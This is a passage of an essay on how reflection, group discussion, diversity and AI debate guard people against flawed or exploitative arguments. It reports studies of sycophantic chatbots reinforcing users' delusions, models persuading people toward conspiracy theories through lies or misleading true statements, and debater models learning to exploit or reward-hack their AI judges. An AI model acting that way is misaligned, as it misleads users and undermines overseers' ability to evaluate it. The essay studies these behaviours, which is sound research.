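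The result about general principles did not hold up as well. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the cases in one order thought it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw the other order. In 2015 the shares were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. However, very few of the philosophers in the later experiment were in conditions like the original ones, so it was not a close replication. The type of case still affected philosophers' views on another principle, about harming someone face to face. The evidence that small nudges change the general principles experts accept is therefore mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that they change experts' judgments of particular cases.

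A minute and a half of reflection is also very different from a month. The participants filled in an online questionnaire with nothing at stake, and nobody showed them the cases in the other order or asked them to explain the difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising and are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist such effects. But the experiment counts against the idea that training and an instruction to think carefully are enough by themselves to prevent them.

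Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might work better. Weather forecasters, for example, can learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained. A philosopher who judges the switch case too harshly because they have just read the push case may never find out that they made a mistake.

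## What discussion and diversity do

Philosophers who had read the boxcar cases in different orders could compare their judgments and ask each other for reasons. How much that helps depends on how well people judge one another's reasons and whether anyone notices the error.

### Strict with other people's arguments, lenient with their own

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning works best when people exchange arguments. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, a speaker gains little by working out the best possible argument in advance. A rough one may be enough, and if it isn't, the listener's objections will show what to improve. Listeners have more to lose, because a bad argument could mislead them, so they should check other people's reasons more carefully than their own, at least when they disagree with the conclusion.

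Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. Participants solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. Then they saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's. About half said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers left them out. Of the rest, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument.

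They also showed some ability to tell good arguments from bad. In the second experiment, they rejected 69% of their arguments for invalid answers but only 43% of those for valid ones. Earlier in that experiment, when asked to justify their first, quick answers, they changed 17% of the invalid ones and 13% of the valid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the people who noticed the swap may have affected these figures, since people with correct answers noticed it more often. Participants' strictness also led them to reject many sound arguments.

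The participants were strict because they thought they had given a different answer. In older experiments that Trouche and colleagues discuss, people who already agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and hardly distinguished valid from invalid ones. An exploit may therefore go unnoticed by a whole group if it supports what everyone in it already believes.

### How a correct minority wins

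The best-known evidence that discussion improves reasoning comes from a puzzle called the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 70% to 80% of people solved the task after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone.

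The groups may have simply followed their most confident members, who happened to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this explanation with another puzzle in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, although most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

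Working alone, 22% of students solved the puzzle, and after discussing it in groups of three to five, 63% did. In 11 of the groups, a member already had the correct answer, and all 11 groups adopted it, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them.

A single written argument also helped. In an experiment with three misleading arithmetic problems, participants who had given a wrong answer and then read another student's argument for the right one switched to it 45% of the time. Participants who had the right answer never changed their minds in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

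Another control came close to directly testing for an exploit. Trouche and colleagues changed the puzzle's question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "no way to tell" correct. They then showed people the same argument for "yes", which was as polished as before but no longer sound. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind. So in the original puzzle, the argument persuaded people mostly because it was sound.

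Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave similar puzzles to 226 students in 12 larger groups. Students in half the groups could discuss the puzzle with their neighbours, while the rest could only look at their neighbours' answers. Discussion spread the correct answer through groups of 14 and 24 people in which only two or three had it at the start. Students who could only look at others' answers improved no faster than people working alone.

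In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues told people who had given a wrong answer how 50 earlier participants had supposedly voted. Even when they were told that 45 of the 50 had chosen the correct answer, nobody switched. When people also saw an argument for each answer, 62% switched if the majority was right and 47% if it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Arguments also stayed convincing when people retold them. In one experiment, people read an argument for the correct answer and wrote their own version, which the researchers showed to new readers. After eight sets of participants, the argument was as convincing as at the start. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete version, 18 wrote a complete one, which suggests that they understood the argument and rebuilt it. An exploit that relied on exact wording would probably weaken as people put it in their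 own words, but one that relied on a plausible but mistaken idea could survive because people would rebuild the mistake too.

These results come from questions with demonstrable answers. Everyone in the group already knows enough to see why the right answer is right, so one person can show the others. Like the mistaken argument about Monty Hall's doors, the wrong answers to these puzzles appeal to most people until someone explains the problem.

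Discussion helped less when one of the conditions was missing. In one of the large groups, nobody had the correct answer before or after the discussion. Trouche and colleagues also gave ten-year-olds a problem about a stamp collector's profit. In five of the 13 groups where at least one child had the correct answer, a wrong answer prevailed, often one from a more confident child. They also cite a study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it, perhaps because none of them knew the concept they needed and there were sensible arguments for the wrong answer.

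Most everyday arguments offer no proof either way. Mercier notes in a review of the theory that psychologists now judge reasoning less by the rules of logic and more by standards suited to everyday arguments, such as how far evidence should change someone's confidence. Two people can reason fairly well by such a standard and still disagree, and neither can settle the matter by working through the cases, as they could in the Paul and Linda problem.

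### When everyone has the same weakness

Having more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose a flawed argument has a 40% chance of convincing any given person, and 101 people vote on it. It wins a majority about 2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 40% of the time if they all respond alike, the same as with one voter.

Real populations probably fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if the 101 people belong to blocs of roughly equal size and everyone in a bloc responds the same way.

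| Independent blocs | Argument wins a majority | Argument wins two-thirds | Argument convinces everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (everyone independent) | 2% | practically never | practically never |
| 11 | 25% | 3% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 (everyone alike) | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting a uniform population into five blocs reduces the chance of a mistaken majority only from 40% to 32%, but it reduces the chance that the argument convinces everyone from 40% to 1%. If whoever sees the flaw can demonstrate it to the others, the group is mistaken only if the argument convinces everyone, so a little diversity helps a lot. If nobody can demonstrate the flaw and the group has to vote, the same diversity helps much less. A supermajority rule, which Ord suggested for irreversible choices, helps a good deal when there are several blocs but not at all when there is one.

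Independence also stops helping if the argument is strong enough. If it has a 60% chance of convincing each person, a majority would accept it in about 98% of votes among independent people, compared with 60% if they all responded alike. When an argument convinces most people separately, the group has to rely on the minority to explain what is wrong with it.

### How much people differ

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, which was arguing against their initial view. This revealed changes during the conversation that measuring opinion only before and after would miss. A statistical procedure sorted 84 of the conversations into two patterns. In 44, people's opinions barely changed. In the other 40, they moved about 11 times as far on average,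 mostly early on, and then went part of the way back.

This suggests that people differ a lot, but it may exaggerate how neatly they divide. Moore and colleagues' procedure splits people into groups even if they vary smoothly. Each person also had only one conversation, so the results can't show whether the same people would resist on another topic. If 40% of people fell for each flawed argument, there would always be others to object, but we could know in advance whom to listen to only if the same people resisted each time.

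If different people responded to very different arguments, a persuader should gain a lot by tailoring each argument to the listener. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tailored arguments in three ways. They gave the model the listener's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal details, or used such details to choose among its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

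A small gain from tailoring is only weak evidence that people are alike. Arguments that work on one person may need little adjustment to work on others, but the models may also have used their information about listeners badly, or learned enough from what listeners said during the conversation.

In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided listeners into 49 overlapping subgroups based on 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI was clearly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was slightly larger among people with less prior knowledge of the issue (7.0 points) than among those with more (5.4). The lead was much larger among people who started out less favourable to the position (8.7 points against 3.7), partly because they had more room to move. These figures compare two kinds of persuader, so a subgroup that resisted both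 equally well would not stand out.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock offers more direct evidence in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). Across many experiments, people on opposite sides of American politics usually moved in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they received the same information, so groups that started far apart remained so. His experiments on political advertisements fit this pattern, with small effects regardless of the audience.

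This suggests that an exploit found in one social or political group would often transfer to others. A deliberating body with members from every party and region would then be less diverse in its vulnerabilities than it looked. But the averages don't show that individuals respond alike, because a minority who moved a long way could account for most of a shift. If so, every group already contains people who resist, and they protect the population by speaking up, provided others listen. Experiments on ordinary political arguments also can't show how people would respond to an argument optimised to exploit a weakness they all share.

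### How groups go wrong

Groups can also be less rational than their members, as Moshman acknowledges. For example, like-minded people can push one another further in the direction they already lean. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked small groups of residents in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and the members of each group agreed more with one another.

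This can happen without social pressure or bad faith. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side of a question. Six people favour the same side, and each knows three arguments for it and one against, chosen at random. If they share them all, each will have on average 8.8 arguments for their side and 4.7 against. The favoured side's lead grows from two arguments to about four, so someone who adds up the arguments will become more confident, although the two sides are equally strong.

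A group can also go wrong through a cascade, in which people copy earlier judgments that were themselves copies. Suppose people judge an argument one after another. Each has a private impression that is right 60% of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided but not why. If the first two both accept the argument, the third should accept it too, even with a contrary impression, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a crowd of any size relies on the impressions of two people. If the first two disagree, their judgments cancel and the process starts again.

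The crowd settles on the wrong answer when two people in a row are misled before two in a row are right, which happens 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%, of the time. If 101 of the same people judged independently and voted, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The cascade is less accurate, even though nobody in it reasons badly, because people see earlier verdicts without the reasons behind them. Asking the hundredth person why they agreed would reveal this.

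Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997 by having people guess which of two urns some coloured balls came from. Claidière and colleagues found that nobody followed a majority of 45 out of 50, which suggests that people are less likely to copy when they have a confident answer of their own. Cascades are therefore a greater danger when people know that their own impressions are unreliable, as they do on many hard questions.

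### One adviser for everyone

People who never meet can still make the same mistake if they consult the same source. Suppose again that each of 101 people would be wrong 40% of the time on their own. They have an AI adviser that is wrong only 20% of the time, and each person has a 50% chance of following it. The average individual error rate falls from 40% to 30%. But whenever the adviser is wrong, about 70% of people are wrong too, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 2% without the adviser.

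Using several AI advisers would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A population that spread its questions over ten models might therefore get far fewer than ten independent opinions. An argument that exploited the advisers could also influence people who had never seen it.

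A shared adviser could also help people disagree well by giving each of them the best objections to their own view, as a stranger might in a group discussion. To do this, it would have to raise objections that its users don't want to hear.

### Long conversations with nobody else

In a long private conversation with a chatbot, there may be nobody to raise such objections. In 2025, journalists and psychiatrists began describing people who had come to hold extraordinary beliefs over weeks of such conversation. Researchers call this process a delusional spiral.

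In August 2025, The New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and had become convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming uses. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after he described it to Google's Gemini chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly false. Asking ChatGPT again had helped about as little as extra search helped KataGo, because each answer came from the same chatbot and built on the same conversation.

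*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Messages in which a chatbot claimed to be sentient, or in which either side declared romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may have kept people talking. People who talked for longer may also have had more chances to reach those subjects.

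These beliefs differ from the exploits in the rest of the evidence. They are often about the user personally, and friends who hear them tend to be worried rather than convinced, so the beliefs don't transfer. But the chatbot takes up whatever the user already suspects and supplies reasons for it, and that process might transfer. People check arguments least when they agree with the conclusion, so an agreeable partner removes the disagreement that would make them careful.

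In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are neither careless nor unwell could also be led astray like this. They simulated conversations between a chatbot that tends to tell users what they want to hear and a user who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for changing one's confidence in response to evidence. Some simulated users became almost certain of something false. This still happened when the chatbot could say only true things, and when users knew it might be flattering them.

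A simplified example shows how true statements can be enough. Suppose a claim is false, and 40% of the relevant facts happen to support it. If it were true, 60% would. Someone who hears a randomly chosen fact should multiply their odds on the claim by 1.5 if the fact supports it and divide them by 1.5 if it doesn't. But the user already likes the claim, so the chatbot looks at three facts before each message and mentions a supporting one if it can. It will find one 78% of the time. After 20 messages, the user will typically have heard about 16 facts in favour and four against. Starting from even odds, they should now think the claim is true by

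1.5¹⁶ / 1.5⁴ = 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

Every fact was accurate, and the user's arithmetic was correct. Their only mistake was to treat the facts as a random sample. If they had known exactly how the chatbot chose the facts, they would have given little weight to the 16 supporting ones and a lot to the four opposing ones, and the same conversation would have left them at nearly 8 to 1 against the claim.

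"Ideal" therefore describes how the user handles evidence, given what they believe about the chatbot. Someone whose expectations of the chatbot were right on average would be wrong in only about 1% of the cases where they became 99% sure. Users would become deluded often only if they misjudged how the chatbot selects what it says. This mistake is easy to make, because a user who knows only that the chatbot might flatter them has to use the same conversation to estimate how much it does. A second person who looked up facts independently would soon notice that the chatbot had left some out.

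The simulation shows that a delusional spiral is possible under certain assumptions, but not that it explains real cases. The evidence that chatbots cause delusions in people is weak. The 19 people in the chat-log study volunteered or were found because something had gone wrong, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without harm. Someone who is becoming unwell may also start talking to a chatbot for hours a day, so the conversations could be partly a symptom.

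Many chatbot users would develop psychosis by coincidence. Roughly 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Among 400 million users, about 100,000 would become ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have long, strange conversations on record. A collection of striking cases therefore can't establish that chatbots have a large effect, though they may have one.

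Randomised experiments have so far covered only a milder effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side more readily became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. This is good evidence that a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a conviction, but the participants weren't delusional, and the experiment didn't follow them for weeks. A longer trial could randomly assign people to chatbots that agree more or less readily, and have some of the chatbots regularly suggest showing the conversation to a friend.

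## Whether opposition and correction favour true conclusions

An agreeable chatbot can mislead people partly because nobody argues back. Adding an opponent helps people find the truth only if false conclusions are easier to argue against than true ones. If advocates can argue equally convincingly for both, and replies weaken both equally, people could examine an argument for centuries without learning whether to believe it.

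A small advantage for true conclusions could be enough, because a majority vote magnifies it when people judge independently. If each person picks the true answer 55% of the time after hearing both sides, a majority of 1,001 people will be right more than 99% of the time.

A false conclusion might be harder to argue for than a true one, or it might be just as easy to argue for but harder to defend once someone replies. Experiments with a lone advocate can test only the first possibility.

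### Arguing for and against the same theory

The earlier experiments on conspiracy theories had AI argue only against them, while *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments on both sides. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale were kept. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages.

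The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that lacked most of its safeguards and was allowed to lie. The model raised belief by 13.7 points on average when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points or lowering it by 12.9.

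Participants got no warning from their own impressions when the AI promoted a theory. They rated its arguments as stronger in that role and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before, and their trust in AI rose more. They thought the AI was about equally unbiased in both roles.

In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 8% when it argued for one, a difference the averages do not show. Small shifts were more common when it argued in favour. The AI seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth in it, and a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. In a reflecting population, a few people who have firmly rejected a false theory might do more good than many who are slightly less sure of it, because they could explain to others what is wrong with it. But Costello and colleagues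 found this pattern only after looking at the data. The scale may also explain part of it, since belief started at about 55 and had more room to fall than to rise.

Conspiracy theories are an imperfect independent check, because some turn out to be true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions with known answers, about physics, probability, logic and facts. In the first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation, GPT-4.5 argued against an answer the student had been unsure about. Students switched 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference well within chance.

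Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when people were already very confident. Perhaps confident people more often knew something they could use against a false argument. The students also did not reflect for long, since their conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute.

Some participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was right. They came to follow the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so hearing several bad arguments in a row evidently did not teach people to recognise the next one.

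### Misleading people with true statements

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.8 points when it argued for one.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
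|---|---|---|
| Most safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary safeguards, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary safeguards, accurate claims only | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Part of this improvement came from the AI failing to do what the researchers asked. In about 15% of the conversations where it should have promoted a theory, it didn't really try. It often began by arguing for the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. A determined persuader would not change sides in this way. Since belief rose by 4.8 points on average across all the conversations, it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. When Costello and colleagues compared theories that the AI would argue both for and against, promotion changed belief by 3.2 points less than debunking did. An honest advocate of a doubtful theory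 was therefore at a modest disadvantage.

The AI could still raise belief with accurate claims by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An advocate might truthfully say that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy had probably killed President Kennedy. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and in 1982 a panel of scientists found that the recording did not show a second gunman. Someone who hears only about the committee will probably give the theory too much credit, and a fact-checker who checks each of the advocate's statements separately will find nothing wrong.

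The most accurate promoting conversations also raised belief in the other two experiments. Costello and colleagues had an AI fact-checker rate every claim. The quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments.

Paltering is harder to correct than lying because there is no false statement to withdraw. Someone has to notice what is missing and explain why it matters. An opponent who knows the subject can do that and has a reason to.

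### How far the correction went

The researchers could not leave people believing what the AI had told them, so after each promoting conversation they told participants that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and checked that they had understood. A second AI, which could read the whole conversation, then rebutted the first AI's claims one by one. Belief ended up 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment, and 3.2 points below with the ordinary GPT-4o.

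People did not cling to their new beliefs. But those who heard only the case against a theory ended up believing it less, with falls of 12.1 and 12.9 points in the two experiments. People who heard the case for the theory first ended about 6 points higher than that group in one experiment and 10 points higher in the other. Some of the original persuasion may have survived the correction, although people may also have been tired by then or paid less attention to another conversation.

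The correction also had advantages that corrections rarely have, because it came within minutes and the researchers themselves told participants they had been misled. Outside a laboratory, the accuser is usually a rival, and the original speaker can make the same accusation in return. No one knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted if the researchers had left them alone, whereas the effect of debunking in the earlier experiments lasted at least two months.

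The correction always came last and always opposed the theory, so these experiments can't separate the effect of being right from the effect of coming last. Researchers could separate them by also running the procedure in reverse, with one AI arguing against a theory, the researchers announcing that it had misled people, and another AI arguing for the theory. If belief rose as far as it fell in the original version, corrections would seem to favour whichever side comes last with the researchers' backing. Participants would need a further, honest correction afterwards.

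### What one advocate can do without lying

Economists have worked out how far an advocate can get by choosing what people learn, even if nobody lies and the listener reasons perfectly. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant whether or not he is guilty. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out, but the judge knows what he chose, and he has to report the result honestly.

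Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation settles the matter completely, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
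| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

He wins 60% of the time. The judge's average belief in guilt does not change, though, because

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

She reaches the right verdict for 70 of the 100 defendants, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor.

The judge's beliefs are all correct, including her belief that half the people she convicts are innocent, so the prosecutor is exploiting her rule for deciding rather than her reasoning. A stricter rule would protect her. If she convicted only when the chance of guilt was at least 90%, the prosecutor could get the 30 guilty defendants convicted, but only about three innocent ones. A population deciding whether to do something irreversible could protect itself similarly, by demanding much more than an even chance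 of being right.

In the same example, the judge's average belief in the guilt of innocent defendants falls from 30% to about 21%, because she ends up at 50% for three-sevenths of them and at zero for the rest. Even an investigation designed to secure convictions therefore moves her towards the truth on average. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, belief in mostly doubtful theories went up. Models like the judge example assume an ideal listener, who understands how the information came about and responds to it rationally (Kamenica, 2019). Participants in the experiments didn't know that the AI had instructions to argue for one side, or which facts it had left out.

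### When rival advocates bring out the facts

Suppose the defence can commission investigations too. Half of the 60 people whom the prosecutor's investigation incriminated are guilty, so the judge only just convicts them. The defence could find proof that two of them are guilty. Of the other 58, 28 are guilty and 30 are innocent, so each has a 48% chance of being guilty and the judge acquits them all. Convictions fall from 60 to two, and 28 guilty people go free.

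The defence cares no more about the truth than the prosecutor does, but each can answer the other's investigation with a further one. When the judge is unsure about someone, the defence gains from revealing more if she would convict, and the prosecutor gains if she would acquit. One side can therefore always improve its result until she knows exactly who is guilty. She then convicts 30 people, all correctly.

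In a more general study of this kind of competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that rivals reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, provided each can add any available information to what the others have revealed. If one side can carry out only certain investigations, competition may produce less information than collusion.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had reached a related result in 1986 for advocates who already know the facts and can hide them but not lie. A sophisticated judge can sometimes reach the right conclusion after hearing only one advocate, by assuming that anything he leaves out would hurt his case. If a prosecutor has a DNA result and doesn't mention it, the judge can infer that it helps the defendant. This works only if she knows what he could have told her.

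Milgrom and Roberts showed that the judge can be much less sophisticated when there are several advocates. She will still reach the right decision if, whenever she is about to make a wrong one, at least one advocate prefers the right one and can show her the facts that support it, because that advocate will speak up.

These results would be reassuring if their assumptions usually held. Real advocates can lie, and listeners often can't check what they say. Someone who would gain from revealing the decisive fact may not know it, or nobody may know it yet. Rivals can also share an interest in keeping quiet; two tobacco companies, for example, may compete fiercely for customers without either mentioning lung cancer.

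The judge also has to recognise what a fact means once she hears it. A sound statistical objection does little good if the audience can't tell it from a bad one. In some arguments, neither side can point to the flaw.

Even an excellent opponent may not have time to answer every misleading claim. Suppose each side has time for 300 words, a misleading claim takes 30, and a proper rebuttal takes 90. One side can make ten claims while the other answers three. If people are swayed by the number of claims they hear, the seven unanswered ones could decide which side they believe. Equal time stops one side from simply talking more, but rebutting a claim can still take longer than making it.

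### Debates before a judge who knows less

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test that strongly supported this idea. People answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In the debate condition, two AI models that could read the story each defended a different answer for three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and they could question the model.

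| Help available | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive. Each advocate wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which also couldn't read the story, chose the one most likely to convince a judge. When AI judges heard only one advocate, they became less accurate as persuasiveness increased. In debates they became more accurate, because debaters improved more when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. Searching for persuasive arguments can therefore lead people towards the truth or away from it, depending on whether anyone is arguing for the other side.

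The debates came close to meeting the economists' assumptions. Both debaters had read the whole story, they had directly opposed aims, and a program marked whether each quotation appeared in the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

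### Debates without hidden evidence

Debate has helped judges less consistently when no text is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges had the same information as the debaters and did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. In 2022, very short debates failed to help even when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge.

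Carro and colleagues tested debate on people with their own prior beliefs. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With only one advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because participants in the debate condition began below 50%. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 of the 16 points. Two other groups also read debates, before discussing them, and began close to 50%. One rose from 52% to 63% and the other from 50% to 54%. Together, the three groups chose the true statement just under 60% of the time after a debate. With about 300 people, that is good evidence that debate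 favours the true side, though by much less than Khan and colleagues found.

Discussing the debate with other people afterwards barely changed accuracy, which went from 63% to 62% in the group that did so. The questions depended on specialist facts, so nobody in the group could demonstrate the answer, as someone can with the puzzles that groups solve well.

However, participants' confidence helped predict whether they were right. After reading a debate, those at least 85% confident in their final choice were right 75% of the time. A population could therefore act only on conclusions that people hold confidently after hearing both sides, although a strong exploit would presumably make people confident too.

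Style can also sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective mysteries. Manipulative rhetoric shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. A shift of that size in the debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments could cancel roughly all of the true side's advantage when only the other side used such rhetoric.

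### What the judge has to do

Experiments with AI judges show more clearly why opposition sometimes fails. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge was substantially more accurate with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, and the critic had no clear effect in the other two.

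In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people may also need an opponent to give them an objection they could not have found themselves and a way to test it.

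Longer exchanges made no measurable difference, and a single independent criticism helped the judge about as much as a debate with rebuttals. This is encouraging for anyone with limited time. It also suggests that debate helped mainly by pointing out a specific error. Someone would still have to be able to find such an error in a longer or vaguer argument.

Carro and colleagues found that debate clearly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. They also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate, after giving some judges a true background belief and others a false one. Discussion favoured errors when all seven were copies of the same model, as judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one only 8.6% of the time. It favoured the truth in panels of different models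 with different personas, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

### Debaters who train against the judge

Most of these experiments measure how judges handle the arguments a model happens to produce. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results show how debate works on average. Someone looking for an exploit would choose whichever false statement and argument worked best on the judge. A judge who is right in 90% of debates might still be wrong every time about a particular kind of claim, and a debater who discovered this could keep making claims of that kind.

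Training gives debaters a way to find such weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, when an AI judge provides the feedback, training with debate produces less reward hacking than the usual method. Reward hacking means earning high marks without doing the task properly. But Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy improved, yet the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Opposition made the training more useful, but debaters could still be rewarded for arguments that persuaded the judge for the wrong reasons.

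## Arguments too costly to check

The critics who helped judges most in the debate experiments pointed to a specific error. In a long argument, a critic may be sure there is an error but unable to find it. Such an argument can be practically safe from refutation even though every step is open to inspection, because checking it takes far more work than writing it.

### What a spot check can find

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, and its conclusion needs all of them. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is about 37%, roughly the same as for an argument with 100 steps that are each 99% reliable.

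Now suppose that it contains exactly one flawed step, and that each reader has time for 50 steps.

| Readers | Chance that someone reads the flawed step |
|---|---|
| One reader, 50 steps at random | 5% |
| 20 readers, all reading the same 50 steps | 5% |
| 20 readers, each choosing 50 steps at random | 64% |
| 20 readers, each taking a different 50 steps | 100% |

Readers who all start at the beginning and give up at the same point are in the second row, however many there are. So are readers who all go straight to the step that looks weakest, if the flaw is in a step that looks strong.

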